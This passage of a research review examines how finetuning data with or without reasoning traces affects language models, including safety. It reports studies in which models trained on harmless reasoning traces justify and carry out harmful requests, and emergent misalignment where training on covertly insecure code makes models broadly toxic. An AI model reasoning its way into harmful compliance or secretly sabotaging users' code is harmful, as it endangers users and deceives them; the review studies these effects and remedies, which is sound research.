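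The result is also weaker evidence for SFT over RL than it seems, because most of the best dataset came from a model already trained with RL. SFT could pass on what that model had learned, but only after the RL training had been done.

### Loss of safety after harmless training

In Ren, Wang and colleagues' experiment, the training that improved reasoning also made the models more likely to carry out harmful requests. They gave 300 harmful requests to Qwen3-14B and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4.1 judged that the response fully carried out the request. The attack success rate was 20.0% before finetuning, 23.3% after finetuning on mathematics without traces, and 53.7% after finetuning on the same mathematics with traces. The rate also rose substantially for the two other base models they tested.

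The finetuned models seemed to comply with harmful requests because they generated justifications for doing so. The original models often gave a short refusal. After training on traces, a model might begin with a warning, reason that the request could be for educational purposes, and then provide the harmful details with some caveats. A keyword-based detector found such self-justifying reasoning in 6.3% of the original model's responses, 31.0% after training without traces and 67.3% after training with them. Across checkpoints of the model trained on traces, the detection rate correlated with the attack success rate at 0.98.

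That correlation doesn't prove that self-justification causes the harm. The detector counts phrases such as legal caveats and educational framing, so a longer trace is more likely to trigger it. Still, the comparison with and without traces is fairly well controlled, because the problems and final solutions were identical. The researchers suggest that the model learned to keep looking for a way to solve every problem, and that it treated its own reluctance as another obstacle. If so, the same persistence improved its coding and made it less safe.

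Models that have already gone through safety training can suffer the same loss. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model with the version DeepSeek had finetuned on R1's reasoning traces. In pairwise comparisons on harmful prompts, GPT-4o judged the original model's response safer 45.7% of the time and the finetuned model's safer 32.3% of the time. The researchers also made DeepSeek's finetuned models skip their reasoning by giving them an empty thinking section. Without further training, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe responses from 36% to nearly 100% on one set of harmful requests. The model evidently still had a tendency to refuse, which its reasoning was overriding.

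This loss does not always happen. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, finetuned chat models on 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. The rate of harmful responses rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.3% to 25.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. Two runs with Qwen2.5-14B and the runs with small Gemma and Ministral models did not meet the paper's definition of the problem, which requires safety to fall while reasoning ability is maintained. Gemma's reasoning got worse and its safety results were mixed, so its exclusion is not evidence that it stayed safe.

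In the two affected models, a simple classifier could still use the model's internal state to tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy. A second classifier, which used the internal state to predict whether the model would refuse, no longer did better than always guessing the more common outcome. The models still represented whether a request was harmful, but that representation was no longer linked to refusal.

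To preserve that link, the researchers first found the direction in the model's internal state that separates refusing from complying. They then added a penalty for moving along it during SFT:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M}\left[(h_\ell - h_\ell^{\text{base}})\cdot s_\ell\right]^2$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the internal state at layer $\ell$, $h_\ell^{\text{base}}$ is that state before finetuning, $s_\ell$ is the refusal direction, $M$ is the set of penalized layers, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty's strength. With the penalty, the rate of harmful responses returned to 10.0% for the smaller model and fell to 11.3% for the larger one. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions dropped by about 3 and 4 points compared with ordinary SFT. For the smaller model, penalizing seven layers did not work because the change moved to later layers, so the researchers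 had to penalize 14.

Another remedy is to add safety examples, and here too their format affects the model's other abilities. Jiang and colleagues finetuned DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model on safe responses to 40,000 prompts, just under half of them harmful, either with or without reasoning traces.

| Safety data | Safe responses to harmful requests | Competitive coding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 39.3% |
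| With traces | 53.4% | 39.6% |
| Without traces | 95.2% | 14.5% |

Training on the responses without traces made the model much safer, but it lost most of its ability at competitive coding. Its scores on two sets of shorter coding problems rose with either dataset, so it could still program but had probably learned to skip the long reasoning that hard problems need. Format alone does not explain the safety gap, because GPT-3.5 wrote the responses without traces and refused more strictly than the model that wrote the others. Zhang, Loye and colleagues' results suggest that a developer can avoid much of this trade-off by using short traces that reach a refusal quickly.

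### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on harmful responses in one narrow area can make it behave badly more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and others discovered this in 2025 when they finetuned aligned models on responses containing insecure code, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to prompts unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

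The damage came from training on examples in which the model gave users flawed code without telling them and for no innocent reason. Finetuning on secure code did not have this effect, and finetuning on insecure code did not have it when the data presented the code as educational, so neither finetuning on code nor the flaws alone were enough to cause it.

The model may have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give such a response. This would fit Anthropic's account of training as selecting a character, since an assistant that secretly sabotages its users' code is probably bad in other ways. According to Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, Soligo and others found that different models with emergent misalignment share a similar direction in their internal states. If one direction affects many kinds of bad conduct, training a model to write insecure code by pushing it along that direction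 would change the other kinds too. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect in its subtitle as an erosion of safety alignment. Erosion alone would not explain why the educational version was harmless, unless the reason given in the prompt also protects the earlier training.

The misalignment can also spread through subliminal learning. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a GPT-4.1 teacher finetuned on this insecure code generated number sequences, and training on those sequences made a student model misaligned.

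The harmless educational version suggests a remedy, which researchers call inoculation prompting. If a dataset contains a behaviour the developer doesn't want, and removing it is impractical, the developer adds a sentence to the training prompts that asks for it. With $x$ as the original prompt, $i$ as the added request and $y$ as the response, training and use then differ:

$$\text{training: } -\log p_\theta(y \mid i, x) \qquad \text{use: } p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x)$$

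Adding a request for the behaviour to the training prompt gives the model a reason for it, so training is less likely to change what the model does without the request. For example, a developer might add "Write code with a security flaw" to each prompt that has an insecure response. The model would then be following an instruction in these examples rather than deceiving its users.

Deliberative alignment removes text from the prompt before training, whereas inoculation adds it. Both methods rely on the fact that what a model learns from a response depends on the prompt it is paired with. Inoculation is limited because the developer has to know which behaviour to ask for, and the model still learns to produce that behaviour on request.

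### Which data leads to which result

The experiments suggest that useful skills tend to carry over when the responses demonstrate a procedure that works on other tasks, such as checking a result, and when the instructions vary in ways that change the correct response. The student model also has to be strong enough to learn the procedure and not just its wording. Training on ethical advice, which improved a Claude model's conduct as an agent, may have worked similarly by teaching the model a way to weigh obligations.

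When every prompt states the same rule and the responses contain only answers, a model can do very well on the training task and still fail when the rule changes. A test with the same wording will not detect this failure. Developers can easily check for it on any task with instructions by renaming the commands, as Lin, Sang and colleagues did.

The subject of the data doesn't reliably predict harmful transfer. Training on mathematics caused it in some models, while training on insecure code with an innocent explanation did not. A better warning sign is data that teaches a habit that would be dangerous in other settings. Traces in which the assistant always finds a way to complete the task contain no examples of stopping, and examples of unexplained sabotage give no reason to think the assistant means well. Whether such a habit spreads also depends on the model, so a developer who finetunes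 on harmless data still has to test afterwards whether the model refuses harmful requests.

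## Can findings from single tasks guide the data for a general assistant?

Findings from single tasks are a useful guide for prompts with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, but a poor one for prompts with no single right response. Zhu and colleagues proposed matching the reasoning in each training response to the difficulty of the prompt, but did not test the idea. Later experiments have varied how much reasoning a general dataset contains, or matched reasoning to difficulty in mathematics. Their results suggest that including reasoning in responses to easy prompts does little harm to the accuracy of capable models, but that including it for some prompts changes how a model responds to others.

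### The proposal

Zhu and colleagues made the proposal in an appendix to their study of 18 tasks. They observed that SFT responses typically include a rationale whatever the task, and that researchers had hardly explored which prompts need one or how detailed it should be. Because rationales had helped mainly with hard tasks, they suggested strengthening, weakening or removing the rationale according to difficulty, which might clean up the data and make models better at following instructions. As a rule, this could be written

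$$\text{rationale}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{none} & \text{if } d(x) < a \\ \text{short} & \text{if } a \le d(x) < b \\ \text{detailed} & \text{if } d(x) \ge b \end{cases}$$

where $d(x)$ is the difficulty of prompt $x$, and $a$ and $b$ are cut-offs that the developer chooses. The paper suggests no cut-offs for general data. It also measured difficulty only for whole tasks, so its results don't show that the harder prompts within a task need more reasoning.

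The rule rests on four assumptions:

- Developers can measure difficulty even when a prompt has no right answer.
- Higher accuracy means a better response.
- Traces on one kind of prompt don't affect the model's responses to other kinds.
- Results from LLaMA-2-7B and similar models also hold for stronger ones.

### Five prompts

The table applies the rule to five requests that a general assistant might receive.

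| Prompt | What the rule recommends |
|---|---|
| An adult ticket costs 12 dollars and children pay half. What do two adults and three children pay? | A detailed rationale for a weak model, and perhaps none for a strong one |
| Is "The battery died after a week" positive or negative? | No rationale |
| Write a letter to a colleague whose father has died. | Undefined |
| Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets? | Unclear |
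| Help me get into my neighbour's email account. | No rationale, which is probably wrong |

The ticket problem and the sentiment label have right answers, so a developer can measure how often a model gets them right without writing out its reasoning. Even for these tasks, the recommendation depends on the model, because a small model may need to write down that the adults pay 24 dollars and the children 18, while a strong one may give the total of 42 directly.

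A developer could measure how long a model reasons before writing the letter, but not whether the letter is correct. Comparing reasoning models with chat models isn't a reliable substitute. In an evaluation of emotional support, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), reasoning models scored about two points below chat models. The researchers first concluded that reasoning made the support worse, but withdrew the claim after making 11 comparisons with reasoning switched on and off in the same models and finding no effect. The study tested prompting rather than SFT, but it gives no reason to expect reasoning traces to make the letter better or worse.

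The medical question is partly checkable, since advice about a particular drug can be wrong. But a good reply also depends on which tablets the person takes, and the model may have to ask. An explanation could help the person decide when to see a doctor, even if the model would have given the right advice without it. The rule is based only on whether the rationale makes the model more accurate, so it leaves out this benefit.

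The rule can give a clear but bad recommendation, as it does for the harmful request. A model trained on fixed refusals may decline nearly every such request, so the task looks easy and a developer following the rule would remove the reasons. But those reasons also help the model avoid refusing harmless requests. The developer could fix the measurement by adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the test.

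### Early mixtures of reasoning and direct answers

Researchers were training models on a mix of responses with and without reasoning well before Zhu and colleagues' proposal. In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, Chung and others (2022) finetuned Google's models on an enlarged version of Flan, a collection of academic tasks. Only nine of its datasets had responses with reasoning steps. Models trained without those nine got worse at problems that call for step-by-step reasoning, and including them prevented this. Models trained on both kinds of data also did better than models trained on either kind alone, both on tests that call for step-by-step reasoning and on tests that don't.

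A few reasoning datasets therefore affected a model's behaviour well beyond their own tasks. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to remove most traces, because the rest may be enough to preserve the ability to reason. But the researchers did not choose the nine datasets by difficulty, so the result does not test the rule. Models that already reason may suffer the same loss. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) points out that developers often adapt such models with datasets that contain answers but no traces, and studies how to keep the models reasoning afterwards.

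Orca 2, a pair of models that Microsoft released in 2023, came closer to fitting the response to the task. The researchers had GPT-4 write training responses using different strategies for different tasks, such as reasoning step by step, recalling relevant facts first or answering directly. Before training, they replaced these instructions with a general one, so Orca 2 had to learn to choose a strategy from the task itself. OpenAI's deliberative alignment later removed safety policies from training prompts in a similar way. Orca 2 did better on reasoning tests than other models of its size, but those models had trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing a strategy for each task.

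### Traces on every general prompt

*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef et al., 2025) reports the most direct test of adding reasoning traces to general data. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 1.3 million general prompts twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. The researchers then finetuned Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on each set of responses. The table shows how many points higher the models trained with traces scored than those trained without them.

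| Tests | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, open-ended | +16.4 | +23.5 | +12.5 | +14.0 | +8.1 |
| General, multiple choice | −6.1 | −0.2 | +3.6 | +5.2 | +8.1 |
| Mathematics, open-ended | +4.7 | +19.6 | +15.5 | +21.3 | +21.1 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | +1.3 | +14.8 | +10.6 | +21.8 | +14.7 |

If traces distract models from easy questions, training on them everywhere should lower scores on the general tests. Scores clearly fell only for the smallest model, on multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice tests include Winogrande, where Zhu and colleagues had found that traces hurt performance, but the scores are averaged over three tests, which could hide a loss on one of them.

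The comparison somewhat favours traces. Boizard and colleagues describe response format as the only difference, but the teacher is probably more accurate when it reasons, so the responses with traces may also contain more right answers. The tests also cover only part of an assistant's work, including reading comprehension and following precise instructions but not refusals, advice or personal writing.

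Traces did more damage when the prompts covered a narrow range. After training on 300,000 mathematics prompts instead, the smallest model scored 23.6 points lower on the general open-ended tests with traces than with direct answers to the same prompts, and the largest scored 1.6 points lower. Traces can therefore be harmful in a narrow dataset even if they are harmless in a varied one, especially for a small model.

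Traces also made responses 5 to 20 times as long, which takes more compute. For the same training compute, a larger model trained on direct answers usually matched or beat a smaller one trained on traces. On general multiple-choice tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on direct answers did about as well as a 3-billion-parameter model trained on traces, while using a fifth of the training compute. The reason to leave traces out of responses to easy prompts may therefore have more to do with saving compute than with accuracy.

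Training on direct answers first and then on reasoning traces, with traces making up 25% of the data, captured most of the gain from reasoning on open-ended mathematics. Mixing the two together, with 25% to 50% traces, improved mathematics while keeping responses short. The researchers varied only the proportion of traces and did not assign them by difficulty. A method that assigns traces by difficulty would have to outperform this simpler approach.

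### Traces in a chat model's data

Data that raises a model's test scores can also make it worse at conversation. Mistral AI added long reasoning traces to the SFT data for its ordinary chat models. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that a larger share of traces raised scores in science and mathematics, but the models began to reflect excessively, talk to themselves and backtrack in their replies, which Mistral considered unnatural for a general chat model. The paper gives no figures for this experiment, so it isn't clear how large a share caused the problem.

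Mistral released separate chat and reasoning models. The data for the reasoning models combined short and long traces from many subjects, including general conversation. These models were still worse at conversation than at hard problems, and preference training after RL substantially improved the two larger ones. Ordinary SFT made the 3-billion-parameter reasoning model so wordy that some of its responses never ended. Mistral reduced the wordiness by training the model to match a teacher's token probabilities.

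JetBrains, which makes programming tools, also built two models from one collection of SFT data. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes an Instruct model trained with the traces removed and a Thinking model trained with the traces kept. The table compares the two after SFT.

| Test | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive coding (LiveCodeBench) | 30.9% | 75.1% |
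| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 29.9% | 20.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 77.4% | 84.8% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 69.3% | 69.1% |
| Harmful responses (HarmBench, lower is better) | 8.4% | 12.2% |
| Help with harmless requests that look harmful (XSTest) | 78.3% | 90.8% |

After SFT, the Thinking model, which was trained on reasoning traces, was much better than the Instruct model at coding but worse at mathematics, although both subjects are hard. After RL, the Thinking model did better at mathematics too, scoring 58.4% against 41.7% for Instruct. Kojic and colleagues think the Thinking model needed RL before its traces became useful for these problems. A developer who compared the two datasets after SFT alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion about mathematics.

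These differences don't measure the effect of traces alone. The Thinking model's data included only conversations with traces, and it trained on about 167 billion tokens, compared with 47 billion for Instruct. Its loss covered only the last reply in each training example. Still, the safety results show why a single measure of difficulty is not enough, since the Thinking model gave more harmful responses but refused fewer harmless requests.

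The Instruct model began to reason openly in its replies during an early RL run, even though reasoning traces had been removed from its SFT data. Near the end of training, its mathematics responses contained 7.3 words such as "wait" on average. JetBrains cut this to 0.6 by lowering the reward for correct responses that contained many of these words.

### Models that switch between thinking and answering

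Some developers train a hybrid model, which writes a reasoning trace or answers directly depending on an instruction that the user or developer adds to the prompt. They usually teach this through SFT on examples of both kinds, each paired with the matching instruction. If training on traces for one set of prompts had no effect on responses to others, the model's direct answers would look like those of a model that had never trained on traces.

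Findings from training on one kind of response don't always hold when the data also contains another. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) finetuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 80,000 mathematics examples. When trained only on direct answers, it solved 53.1% of MATH-500 problems, using an average of 430 tokens on each. A model trained on five reasoning traces for every four direct answers solved 77.4% in its direct mode, but used an average of 2,971 tokens. Its direct answers contained many words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which never appeared in the other model's answers.

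Direct answers became shorter when the two kinds of response in the mixture came from different questions, when the data contained more direct answers, and when there were more examples overall. Training on traces alone before adding the mixture also shortened them. With 20,000 examples, this order cut direct answers on MATH-500 from 2,214 tokens to 870.

Wang and colleagues combined some of these changes in a new recipe with 140,000 examples. Compared with their original mixture, it shortened direct answers on MATH-500 from 1,086 tokens to 586, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 63%. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper reports both 2,971 and 1,086 tokens for an 80,000-example mixture. On science and engineering exam questions, the recipe shortened direct answers from 2,014 tokens to 957, but accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6%, evidently because the unwanted reasoning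 had been helping.

Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, measured how much hidden reasoning of this kind contributes when developers train only the direct mode of a hybrid model. They recorded the average difference between a model's internal states when it reasons and when it answers directly. Training moved the direct mode towards the reasoning mode. The researchers then pushed the internal state back by the same amount while the model answered, and calculated the share of the improvement that disappeared:

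$$\text{leakage ratio} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{trained}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{pushed back}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{trained}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{original}}}$$

If training raises accuracy from 20% to 40% and pushing the state back lowers it to 30%, the ratio is 0.5, so half the gain depended on renewed reasoning. Across nine trained versions of three models, the ratio ranged from 0.42 to 0.79. Pushing the state in a random direction had almost no effect, so the drop in accuracy wasn't just general damage. For the two Qwen models, SFT moved the state more than twice as far towards reasoning as RL did at the same accuracy. The tests covered only 120 competition mathematics problems, where reasoning is especially useful.

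These results matter for any comparison of responses with and without rationales, because a model trained on "direct" answers may do better because it has started to reason in its reply. Researchers therefore have to check what the responses contain as well as whether they are right. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) concludes that better data and training reduce the mixing of reasoning and direct-answer modes but don't eliminate it, and proposes separating the two modes in the model's architecture.

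Zhu and colleagues' rule would probably have the same problem. A hybrid model at least gets an explicit instruction for each mode. A model trained under the rule would have to infer from the prompt alone whether to reason, so training on reasoning traces for mathematics could easily affect how it writes letters.

### Matching reasoning to difficulty

Several methods match the amount of reasoning in a response to the question's difficulty, which they measure in different ways. *QFFT, Question-Free Fine-Tuning for Adaptive Reasoning* (2025) includes a comparison method that uses 850 hard and 850 easy questions. The hard questions are those that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fails. The method pairs these with long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, and the easy ones with ordinary responses from a larger Qwen model. *AdaCtrl* (2025) uses a mathematics dataset's own difficulty ratings. Each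 training response starts with the label "Easy" or "Hard", so the model learns to classify a problem's difficulty before setting the length of its response. In *Concise Reasoning, Big Gains* (2025), a model rates each question as easy, medium or hard, then rewrites a long reasoning trace to suit that level.

*Less is More Tokens* (Waheed, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method on about 125,000 mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini rated each problem from 1 to 10 and shortened its trace accordingly. The researchers then finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's traces. The table shows the model's accuracy and average response length.

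| Training | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 88.0%, 553 tokens | 35.0%, 6,360 tokens |
| SFT on shortened traces | 88.5%, 244 tokens | 8.4%, 864 tokens |
| The same SFT, then DPO | 86.9%, 498 tokens | 31.7%, 5,724 tokens |

SFT on the shortened traces worked well for easy problems and ruined performance on hard ones. This doesn't refute the rule, because the shortening didn't follow it closely. GPT-4o-mini removed 79% of the text from traces for the easiest problems and about 90% for most of the harder ones. SFT also made the model's token use vary less with difficulty. The original model used 11.5 times as many tokens on AIME as on GSM8K, and the finetuned model used only 3.5 times as many.

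DPO restored most of the accuracy but also most of the length, even though its training pairs marked the shorter traces as better. No version of the experiment shortened every trace by the same proportion, so we can't tell whether adjusting for difficulty helped. With 1.5-billion-parameter models, a different method that controls length through RL scored slightly higher on AIME (24.4% compared with 23.4%) and used about a third as many tokens.

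Yu and colleagues review research that gives the rule some support, finding that the best traces are longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. Difficulty therefore has to be measured for the student being trained. Relying on another model's rating or a fixed label in the dataset could result in long traces for problems that the student already solves easily.

### Which assumptions hold up

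Developers can measure difficulty well enough when a program can check the answer. For open-ended prompts, people or a judge model could compare the student's responses with and without reasoning, so developers would not need to estimate difficulty separately.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a general assistant's quality. Training on the same data made Mistral's chat models better at science but worse at conversation. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that traces improved calibration on some tasks where they didn't improve accuracy.

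The weakest assumption is that examples don't affect one another. Zhu and colleagues' experiment with mixed tasks doesn't test it, because they did not report a mixture with rationales only for the hard tasks. The hybrid models show that training on such a mixture can cause reasoning to appear in answers meant to be direct.

The results hold only partly for stronger models. Reasoning traces still help them with hard problems, but Boizard and colleagues' larger student models also gained from them on general questions. For these models, the main reasons to leave traces out are cost and the style of the replies.

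### An experiment that would test the proposal

A direct test would start with a varied set of prompts, including all five kinds in the table above. A teacher would write a trace and a reply for each prompt. Researchers would keep the reply the same in every version of the dataset and change only which prompts have a trace:

| Version | Prompts with a trace |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| All | Every prompt |
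| By difficulty | The hardest 30% |
| Reversed | The easiest 30% |
| Random | A random 30% |
| By benefit | The 30% where reasoning most improves the student's own response |

Keeping the replies identical would prevent the teacher's reasoning from also improving the answers. Hard prompts tend to have longer traces, so the researchers would have to adjust the shares until the four partial versions had the same number of trace tokens. They would need to test stated reasons separately, because adding reasons changes the reply. A further comparison could give the hard prompts either short or long traces to test how much detail those traces need.

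To measure interference, the researchers would remove traces from the mathematics data alone and check whether the model's letters, medical advice and refusals changed. Programs could score the mathematics, doctors could rate the medical advice, and people could compare the letters without knowing which model wrote them. The safety tests would have to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The researchers should also report calibration and response length, use student models of several sizes, and repeat each run. They should test again after RL, because Mellum 2's results in mathematics reversed at that stage.

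The proposal would be strongly supported if assigning traces by difficulty beat both random and reversed assignment. If all three did equally well, the amount of reasoning in the data would matter more than which prompts have it. If assigning traces by how much they improve the response did best, developers should measure that improvement instead of difficulty. And if including traces on every prompt gave the best responses of all kinds, the only reason to remove any would be to save compute.
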